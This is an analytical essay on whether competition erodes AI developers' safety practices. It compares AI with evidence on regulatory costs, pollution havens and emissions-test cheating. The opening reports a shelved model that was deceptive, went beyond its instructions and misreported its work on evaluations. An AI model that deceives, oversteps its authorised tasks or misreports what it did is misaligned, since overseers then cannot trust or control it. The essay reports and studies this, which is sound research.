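OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done.

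The main drawback was delay. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for an improvement. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A smaller company with no other strong model to sell would have lost more.

An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work would also have harmed customers, so competition may have encouraged OpenAI to shelve the model, much as it encourages the travel agencies in Tsoy's model to prevent accidents. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept the same delay for a safeguard that protects only outsiders. Politics may also have mattered, since the announcement came a day before major AI companies signed the White House accord.

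OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This fits the events of August and September. But any company would prefer to attribute a delay to caution rather than technical trouble, so the claim would be more convincing with the original release dates and the reason for each postponement.

### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them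 to delay publication.

These arrangements take up staff time, put trade secrets at some risk, and could delay a release if an assessor finds a serious problem. But they may help companies trust each other. Assessors would make it harder to race in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, and Anthropic's promises about rivals depend on strong evidence of what those rivals do.

OpenAI's announcement so soon after Anthropic's looks like competition that strengthens safety, though governments were pushing in the same direction. Anthropic calls such competition a "race to the top" and cites its first Responsible Scaling Policy as an example, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. But at a government summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and the White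 House accord calls for outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI might each have let assessors in even if the other had not.

### Whether competition caused these decisions

The next table sorts the decisions by what the developer saved or gave up, and gives the strongest explanation for each that doesn't depend on pressure from rivals.

| Decision | Saved or incurred | Explanation other than competition |
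|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Could save delay and lost capability later | Safeguards protect fewer people if a rival has none |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Saves a possible delay of months or years | The targets were unachievable and distorted risk assessments |
| OpenAI's shorter testing | Saves delay | Automated tests are faster |
| Anthropic's less frequent testing | Saves money and staff time | Less frequent tests can be more thorough |
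| OpenAI's slowdown in August | Incurred delay and computing costs | A hacking incident and a political threat |
| OpenAI's shelved model | Incurred delay and lost capability | The model failed OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Outside assessors at both companies | Incurred money and a risk of delay | The White House accord |

Most of the savings are in time. No developer in these cases removed a working safeguard because it made a model less capable, although most experiments on the alignment tax measure lost capability. If competition weakens safeguards, it seems to do so mainly by making developers unwilling to wait. This conclusion is tentative because companies announce the releases they postpone but rarely mention the tests they skip. There is also no event to record when a developer never adopts a burdensome safeguard.

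Like the experiment, the company record offers no comparison without competition, because every frontier developer always has close rivals. Researchers could instead compare stronger and weaker pressure, and a rival's unexpected release would be a good test. If competition shortens testing, a company should cut its planned tests in the weeks after such a release and make no similar cuts at other times. If automation is the reason, testing should get shorter whenever the testing software improves, and the number of problems discovered after the company's own releases shouldn't rise.

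Comparing different safeguards in the same company would also help. If the economic models are right, competition should weaken protection against misuse before it weakens reliability, whereas a general effort to save money would be more likely to affect both. A third test is whether Anthropic delays a model to make it safer once it has a clear lead. If it does, its claim that rivals were the obstacle will look much stronger. If it doesn't, competition was probably not the main reason it dropped its promise to pause.

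All these tests need records that companies seldom publish, such as planned and actual testing hours, original release dates, and the reasons managers gave before a decision rather than after it. Outside assessors are well placed to collect these records. They could also publish combined figures for several companies, which would reveal less about any one company's plans.

OpenAI says it supports international standards for when development should slow or stop, and Anthropic says it wants third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's systems are safe. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own account of the collective-action problem. A company's lobbying is therefore further evidence about its motives. If a company blames its rivals for its own weak safeguards but opposes a rule that would bind them all, it probably has another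 reason for keeping those safeguards weak.

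## What regulation has cost firms in other industries

A rule that binds every developer would stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones, but it could still make all of them less productive. Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured this effect. Economists have decades of evidence from other industries, where the average cost of regulation to established firms has ranged from a fraction of 1% of production costs to about 5% of output.

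### How economists measure the cost of a rule

Before a rule takes effect, regulators usually make an engineering forecast of its cost. They estimate what a typical plant will spend on equipment and staff, then multiply by the number of plants. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives the example of 100 plants that must each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The forecast is $20 million, or about $2,700 per unit removed. If the plants had been emitting only 50 units each, the total is still $20 million, but each unit removed costs $8,000.

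After a rule takes effect, economists can survey firms about what they spent. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, in which compliance costs ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. Firms that dislike a rule have a reason to report high figures, and their accounts may miss both disruption and savings. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of steelmaking in which total costs rose by up to $12 for each dollar of reported pollution spending, and another of 11 industries in which they rose by 80 cents.

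A third method compares regulated plants with similar unregulated ones, or firms on either side of a size threshold. It can capture hidden costs and savings, but only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

These comparisons often use total factor productivity (TFP), the output a firm gets from a given quantity of inputs. With output Q, labour L, capital K and a weight α for labour, a simple version is

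$$\text{TFP} = \frac{Q}{L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose α is 0.6, and a rule requires a factory to assign 2% of its workers to compliance and 5% of its capital to pollution filters. The factory still pays for all its workers and machines, but fewer of them produce goods it can sell, so its TFP falls by 3.2%.

### The Clean Air Act and American factories

Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators decide each year whether each county meets national standards for several air pollutants. In counties that fail the standard for a pollutant, heavy emitters of it face stricter rules and often have to install specific equipment. In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) studied nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. They measured how a plant's productivity changed when its county's status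 changed, using cleaner plants as a comparison to account for local economic conditions.

Stricter rules lowered the total factor productivity of surviving heavy emitters by 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect varied widely by industry. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17%, while pulp and paper plants gained 2.5%.

The 2.6% estimate leaves out plants that closed, which the rules had probably hurt most. The rules added 0.4 percentage points to a yearly closure rate that averaged 3.7%. When Greenstone and colleagues assumed that every plant that closed had done worse than the median plant, their estimate of the loss rose to 3.3%.

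This correction may be too large. As they describe the method, if 6 plants in 100 close, the median of all 100 lies at the 44th percentile of the survivors. But only 94 plants survive, and the 44th of 94 is near the 47th percentile, which would make the correction about half as big. However, a method with stronger assumptions gave corrections about three times as large as theirs.

The second correction is for prices, because the data record revenue and a plant that makes less but charges more can appear to have lost nothing. Across American manufacturing, prices rose by about 0.35% for each 1% fall in productivity, so the measured loss is 65% of the real one. With both corrections, Greenstone and colleagues put the productivity loss at 4.8% (their rounded figures would give 5.1%). That is about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits. They did not subtract the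 health benefits of cleaner air.

The census records ready-mixed concrete output in cubic yards as well as dollars, so changes in price can be separated from changes in productivity. Under the stricter rules, the amount of concrete produced from the same inputs fell by 3.3%, though this estimate is not statistically significant. Prices rose by 2.7%, so productivity measured by revenue fell by only 0.6%.

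The loss also continued after the year in which the rules applied. In a sample of plants at least three years old, a year under the stricter rules lowered productivity by 1.7% in that year and by a total of 3.1% over that year and the next two. Pollution equipment stays in a factory after it is installed, and it adds nothing to output.

### Forecast costs and realised costs

The published version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington et al., 2000) compares costs forecast before a rule took effect (ex ante) with costs measured afterwards (ex post). It covers 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

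For rules from the two main American agencies, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators underestimated unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, about as often as they overestimated them. Total costs were still lower than forecast, partly because many rules achieved less than regulators expected. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, for example, firms spent far less than forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply.

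Other savings were real. Devices that remove sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke caught about 95% of it, though regulators had expected 80–85%. When American regulators estimated the cost of phasing out ozone-destroying gases in 1986, nobody could produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but most new American cars used it in their air conditioning from 1991. Officials expected a limit on traces of a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy three.

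Savings were most consistent when firms could choose how to meet a target, for instance by trading pollution permits. The 1999 paper covers eight rules that used such incentives, and regulators had overestimated the cost of seven. But these rules may not be typical, because economists mostly study rules with good data and are especially interested in incentives.

A forecast that was accurate when regulators made it can also be wrong by the time the rule applies. Regulators spent two years writing the rule on ozone-destroying gases, and during that time industry worked hard to find alternatives. If the same rule had been imposed immediately, it might have cost roughly what regulators had predicted. Firms may therefore pay less for a rule if they have time to prepare for it.

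### Data protection, and the apps that disappeared

The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, requires firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. Demirer and colleagues studied 37,304 customers of a large cloud-computing company, comparing firms that operated only in the EU with American firms in the same industries that had used similar amounts of storage or computing. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than if they had followed the American trend.

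The researchers then modeled how firms combine data with computation, and estimated that a 22% rise in the cost of data would explain these cuts. But data made up only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computation, and that spending was a small part of their total costs. Production costs therefore rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software, or €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

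These figures exclude fixed costs, such as employing a data-protection officer, and any effect on innovation. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud computing. Storing less data may also have been one of the law's aims, just as a model trained on filtered text is supposed to lack dangerous knowledge.

Demirer and colleagues followed firms that were already steady customers before the law, so they could not see businesses that never started. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, measured entry and exit directly in data on 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implies that app use and the benefit to consumers each fell by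 about a third in the long run.

These losses are far larger than a rise of less than 1% in production costs, but the evidence for them is weaker. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and probably overestimated the exits. Without a group of apps that the law did not affect, any other change in the store around May 2018 could be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR.

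### French labour rules and the cost of growing

A rule can also reduce innovation by making firms reluctant to grow. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) used patents to measure innovation at 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms holding a patent generally rose with firm size, but it dropped among firms with just under 50 employees.

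Firms choose their own size, so those just below the threshold may differ from the rest in other ways. Aghion and colleagues therefore also tested how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Higher demand normally led to more patents, but the increase was much smaller in firms with 45 to 49 employees, which would soon face the extra duties if they grew.

Aghion and colleagues used a model fitted to these patterns to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profit and lower innovation across the economy by 5.7%. This would reduce yearly economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The 5.7% depends on the model, and only 4,084 of the firms ever filed a patent. The effect was limited to minor inventions. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this is because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway prefers an invention that will take it well past 50 employees.

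### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can push firms to find better ways of working. In the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, firms respond to a rule by innovating, which recovers some of its cost. In the strong form, which is the equivalent of an alignment bonus, the innovations save more than the rule costs, so firms become more productive than they would have been without the rule.

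The weak form has reasonable support. Besides the new coolant, Harrington and colleagues describe a rule that limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make the plastic PVC. Within a year, industry had commercialised a process that reduced exposure and improved production. But Harrington and colleagues warn that a fall in costs does not prove that the rule caused the innovation. For example, sulphur dioxide became cheaper to control partly because of competition and innovation among the railways that carried low-sulphur coal.

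The French results show that a rule can also discourage innovation, but they do not directly test Porter's idea, because the labour rules penalise growth rather than giving firms a technical problem to solve.

Evidence for the strong form is thin. Greenstone and colleagues found that carbon monoxide rules raised productivity, but almost all of that gain came from oil refineries, where losses from sulphur dioxide rules roughly cancelled it out. Pulp and paper plants are a better example because they gained overall. On average, though, the clean air rules lowered productivity. The study could underestimate the benefits of innovation because it compares regulated plants with unregulated plants in the same industry, so it misses gains from inventions that spread to both.

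Critics of the strong form ask why a firm would need a rule to make it adopt a profitable improvement. One answer is that managers miss some improvements, as the unconstrained box-pushing robot did in the benchmark experiments. A rule can produce this kind of gain only where firms have missed something, so past gains are a poor basis for predicting what the next rule will cost.

### What AI rules are expected to cost

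Nearly all estimates of what AI rules cost are forecasts, and most come from people with an interest in the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU AI Act, including simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected the simpler requirements to save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from its wider digital package at up to €5 billion by 2029.

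These are forecasts of savings by the body that wanted the changes, which gave it a reason to make them look large. If the €225 million figure is right, the original duties cost these companies at least that much a year, but the figure doesn't show the Act's total cost. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) notes that the standards companies will use to comply were also late. An amendment in July 2026 then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Nobody can measure what those duties actually cost until they take effect.

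In the United States, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has collected official estimates and compared them with answers from chatbots. He asked each chatbot to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need. The table shows first-year hours per company from Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
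|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Proposed federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concludes that governments may be underestimating the burden. But the chatbots had no company records to work from, and their answers for the federal rule differ by a factor of four. The official figures have weaknesses too. Economists produced California's estimates for the state government, which was writing the rules. The federal figure comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies, so if the rule covered only five, each would need 1,000 hours. Trade groups for the affected companies called the 5,000 hours a serious underestimate.

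Rinehart's ten-year totals for California, $18–28 billion, look about ten times too high. The official assessment puts the cost of the automated-decision rules at $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million in each later year. That adds up to $2.0–3.1 billion over ten years, or less if future costs are discounted.

Laws aimed at the most advanced models are estimated to require little paperwork relative to the size of the companies they cover. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Rinehart (2025) opposed an earlier version of the bill in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, and again used chatbots to estimate the work of complying. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after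 that. Even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in his other article, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue.

The final law probably requires less work than that version, which included regular outside audits. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final law's section on safety frameworks uses the same language as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a narrower successor to an earlier bill, without that bill's yearly audits and with penalties capped at $1 million per violation.

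Counting hours leaves out the cost of delayed releases, which could be the largest. The earlier New York bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If such a rule delayed a model by even a month, the developer would probably lose much more than $1.1 million. A rule that only requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans is less likely to delay a release.

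### How far the comparison with AI training goes

The final-performance loss in a training experiment is similar to a loss of total factor productivity, because in both cases researchers hold the inputs roughly constant and measure how much less the constrained system or factory achieves. But the percentages are not interchangeable. A factory that loses 5% of its output can usually restore it with about 5% more labour, capital and materials. A language model that loses 5% of its performance may need far more than 5% extra training computation to recover it, because each additional unit of computation improves the model less than the one before.

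An alignment tax measured with an early method resembles a cost estimate made before a regulation takes effect. Later experiments avoided most of the loss that the first safety training caused in reasoning models, much as industry found cheaper replacements for ozone-destroying gases. However, the first experiment measured the effect of a crude method, whereas the regulatory estimate is a prediction. Some apparent savings are also misleading in both fields. Coke producers saved money by not complying, and some safety training reduces accuracy only slightly because it leaves the model giving harmful answers.

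The comparison fails for effects between firms, because a training experiment cannot measure closures, start-ups that never launch or higher prices for customers. In the clean air study, accounting for closures and prices raised the estimated loss from 2.6% to 4.8%. Nobody knows how large the same corrections would be for AI. They could matter most for small developers, because an audit or a safety team costs a small company a larger share of its revenue.

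Prices also affect who bears the loss. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a producer's closest competitors usually face the same local rules, and all of them can raise their prices. An AI developer that adopts costly safeguards has to absorb more of the cost if its rivals haven't adopted them. A common rule would let developers pass some of the cost on to customers, unless a developer not covered by the rule could sell to the same customers for less.

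## Whether competition weakened standards in regulated industries

A firm that escapes a costly rule can undercut firms that follow it, and this could weaken standards in three ways. Production could move to places with looser rules, governments could relax their rules to keep it, or firms could stay where they are and skimp on compliance. Studies of other industries have found that some production does move and that some firms do skimp on compliance. The evidence that governments compete by relaxing their rules is much weaker, and strict jurisdictions sometimes lead others to tighten theirs.

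### Production that moves to looser rules

The pollution-haven hypothesis predicts that freer trade will shift polluting industries to countries with lax environmental rules. Taylor recalls in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* that during the debate over NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, people used the hypothesis to predict an environmental disaster in Mexico and lost jobs in the other two countries.

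Early studies found little sign of such a shift, partly because most of them compared different industries at a single point in time. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) shows how misleading such comparisons can be, using data on about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. The United States tended to import clean goods from Mexico and polluting goods from Canada, although Canada had the stricter rules. This was probably because Mexico had an advantage in labour-intensive industries, which are fairly clean, and Canada in industries based on natural resources, which are not. When Levinson and Taylor followed each industry over time, net imports from both countries rose most where American pollution-control costs had risen most.

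Even this comparison can miss part of the effect, because average reported costs cover only the firms that remain. Suppose a sector has two industries of equal size. The dirty one spends 10% of its value added on pollution control and the clean one spends 2%, so the average is 6%. A stricter rule raises these shares to 12% and 3%, and the dirty industry moves abroad. The sector's average is now 3%, so its measured costs have halved while its imports have risen.

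To avoid this problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's costs from conditions in the states where it operated, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. These conditions can affect how strictly a state regulates but should have little to do with one industry's foreign trade. With this correction, they estimated that higher pollution-control costs raised the average industry's yearly net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, compared with $6 million and $53 million without it. The larger figures equal about 10% of the growth in trade with the two countries over the period.

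The main weakness is that the predictors failed a standard statistical test of whether they affect trade only through pollution costs. The correction would be unreliable if, for example, rising incomes in a state also changed what its factories exported. The effect stayed positive with other sets of predictors, but its size varied about threefold.

Averages across industries also hide differences in how easily each industry can move. *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, by Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), found that pollution-control costs were small and unrelated to trade in most industries, and that the industries with the highest costs were the least able to relocate. Among polluting industries that could move easily, higher costs raised imports. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies in which stricter American policy increased net imports, but notes that the studies didn't examine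 how production or pollution changed abroad. The studies therefore show that American firms lost some business to foreign ones, but not how much pollution moved with it.

### Governments that watch their competitors

If firms can leave, governments have a reason to relax their rules. American states are a useful test because federal law sets minimum pollution standards but leaves most of the enforcement to the states. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. The basic model is

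$$E_i = \delta \sum_{j \neq i} \omega_{ij} E_j + \text{controls}$$

where E is a state's yearly number of inspections or penalties per regulated facility, and ω is the weight given to each competitor, in this case larger for states with more people. If δ is above zero, a state enforces more when its competitors do and less when they do.

Konisky found clear evidence that states respond to each other. They tend to move in the same direction as their competitors, but this is just as consistent with a race to the top, in which states copy each other's improvements. In a race to the bottom, states would relax regulation when competitors are laxer and ignore competitors that are stricter. States did not show this pattern.

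A companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), tested whether the states most vulnerable to competition responded most strongly to it. It found modest evidence of this for states with small economies. Contrary to the prediction, states whose industries could move easily showed no response in any of six tests, while states with less mobile industries responded in five. Where states did respond, a 10% change in competitors' enforcement was associated with a change of roughly 7–16% in their own. The upper end of that range is implausible, because enforcement would rise or fall without limit if every state overreacted to the others. The paper also measured enforcement by counting inspections, which is a poor guide to how strict each one was.

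Other studies of American states have produced conflicting results. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the lopsided pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules, with states adjusting when they were stricter than their competitors. Fredriksson and Millimet, whose work Konisky summarises, found the opposite pattern in the costs of pollution control, with states following competitors that were already stricter. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (2021), Woods studied state laws that forbid agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and concluded that economic competition between states had helped these laws spread. These laws cannot lower a state's standards below the federal minimum, so a common minimum limits the damage even where states compete by weakening their rules.

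Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others too. The link was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves. A government that wants to attract investors can stop enforcing a law without the publicity of repealing it.

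Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, object that studies of this kind don't separate declines in standards from improvements. They looked only at how countries responded after their closest export competitors' standards fell, and gave more weight to competitors that sold similar goods in large quantities. In two samples covering most of the world over nearly three decades, they found no race to the bottom. This doesn't settle the matter, because they examined competition for export markets, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati focused mainly on competition for foreign investment.

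Theory is also inconclusive, because Im and McLaren (2021) show that globalisation could either weaken or strengthen labour rights. In their model, stronger rights can deter foreign companies but never attract them, which should favour a race to the bottom. But stronger rights also transfer income from those companies to local workers, so a government may still gain by strengthening them.

Competition might also deter governments from raising standards, even if it doesn't lead them to lower existing ones. Researchers call this regulatory chill. It is harder to detect than a race to the bottom because there are no repealed laws or cancelled inspections to count.

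### Strict markets that raise standards elsewhere

Rules can also spread from strict places to lax ones. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's limits on car emissions. Carmakers built cars that met the limits so they could sell in California, which gave them less reason to resist similar limits in other states.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide even if no other government adopts them. The effect requires a large market whose regulators are willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as sales to European consumers, and making separate versions for different markets must cost more than making one that meets the strictest rules. A company could avoid EU limits on factory emissions by moving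 its factory out of Europe, but any products it sold there would still have to meet EU product rules.

Vogel's and Bradford's evidence is mostly case studies, which are good for explaining how a particular rule spread but don't show how often this happens. Some statistical work supports the same conclusion. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites Prakash and Potoski's argument linking the spread of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, to countries' major export markets. However, ISO 14001 sets out procedures, so its adoption doesn't prove that companies polluted less.

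### Firms that cut corners

New York requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. But they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail, and then earn money from servicing and repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and compared similar cars at garages with more and fewer nearby rivals. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, the increase equals about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

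The effect appeared where garages had a business reason to cheat. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient. Extra rivals also did not affect the results for cars from 2001 or later, whose tests were harder to manipulate. Newly opened garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. However, garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure competition caused the difference.

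A study from Chile has a stronger design and finds a much larger effect. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The Chilean government decides how many companies may test cars in each area, and about half of the areas had only one. When the government let in another company, the share of cars that passed the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so those stations rejected about half as many. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20%.

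Most of the damage came with the first competitor. That would explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had several garages to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many testing companies, they also found almost no effect.

The Chilean results are also uncertain because the government mostly added companies where the number of cars was growing, and more cars would raise pollution even if every test were honest. Pass rates also began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. The researchers think existing stations were building a reputation for easy tests, since they knew about the competitor a year in advance, but another local change could also explain the early rise.

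Stations became equally lenient on the mechanical safety of cars, yet traffic accidents did not increase. The researchers suggest that drivers who learn of a fault repair it later or drive more carefully, because they could be hurt themselves. Drivers have no similar reason to repair a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people. This fits the prediction from the economic models of AI that competition damages safeguards for outsiders more than those that protect the customer.

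Financial pressure could have a similar effect in airlines. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents and incidents, especially at the smaller airlines. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 but found that they were least safe when their financial results were close to target, perhaps because a small saving could then decide whether they met it. According to BYU, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results missed or exceeded its target. Neither study measures competition directly, and an airline can lose money because of fuel prices or poor management as well as strong rivals.

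### Why some standards held

Airline accident rates continued to fall after the United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978, even though competition increased. Many people had feared that airlines would save money on quality that passengers couldn't see, a concern Rose discusses in a review of the period. But airlines are under strong pressure to stay safe, because crashes are highly visible, airlines have to compensate the victims, and government inspectors can ground their aircraft. A garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test faces much weaker pressure, because nobody can trace a case of asthma to one test.

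Inspection works badly when the inspector depends on the firm or person being inspected. Barahona and colleagues report Hubbard's finding that government officials in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did. Stricter limits don't solve this. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Heavy penalties may not be enough either, since Chilean stations cheated even though they could lose their right to operate. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each area a single testing company, or assigning drivers to a station and making them pay to switch.

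Access to a large market can also keep standards from falling if the regulator checks products before or after they enter it. Without checks, an exporter can promise to meet the standard and save money by ignoring it.

### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its staff or data centres. It would have to withhold the product from European customers or offer them a different version. A developer can switch a classifier on in one country and off in another, but it can't easily train a separate frontier model for each market. European rules about how developers train models are therefore more likely to spread worldwide than rules about filters or paperwork.

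The Act's most detailed duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products like medical devices. The July 2026 amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission said the main reason was that the technical standards were late. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission presented the wider package of changes as a way to help European businesses grow.

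More than 100 civil-society groups opposed that package in an open letter in November 2025, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights. Critics of the delay argue that it leaves people unprotected and rewards companies that failed to prepare. The delay could also have a lasting effect. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

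The postponement is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. Late standards were an obstacle, and firms in other industries have often spent less on complying with rules when they had time to prepare. But concern about competitiveness was also explicit. If the late standards were the main reason, the EU should keep to the new dates once companies have the standards. A second postponement after that, or one that followed looser rules in the United States or China, would be much stronger evidence of regulatory competition. How strictly the rules are enforced will matter as much as when they take effect, since the labour study suggests that governments relax enforcement more readily than law.

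### The White House accord and the choice of auditor

The White House accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

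A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks harming its reputation and its relations with the government, but it does not face a fine. The accord could still make safety more visible, depending on what the auditors publish and whether they all apply the same standards.

The emissions tests suggest that if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors may compete by being lenient, as garages do. An AI audit attracts more attention than a single car test, and an auditor that approved a dangerous model could lose its reputation. But losing a client also does more harm to an auditor that has only a few large ones. The government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies or by paying them from a common fund, with developers still covering the cost.
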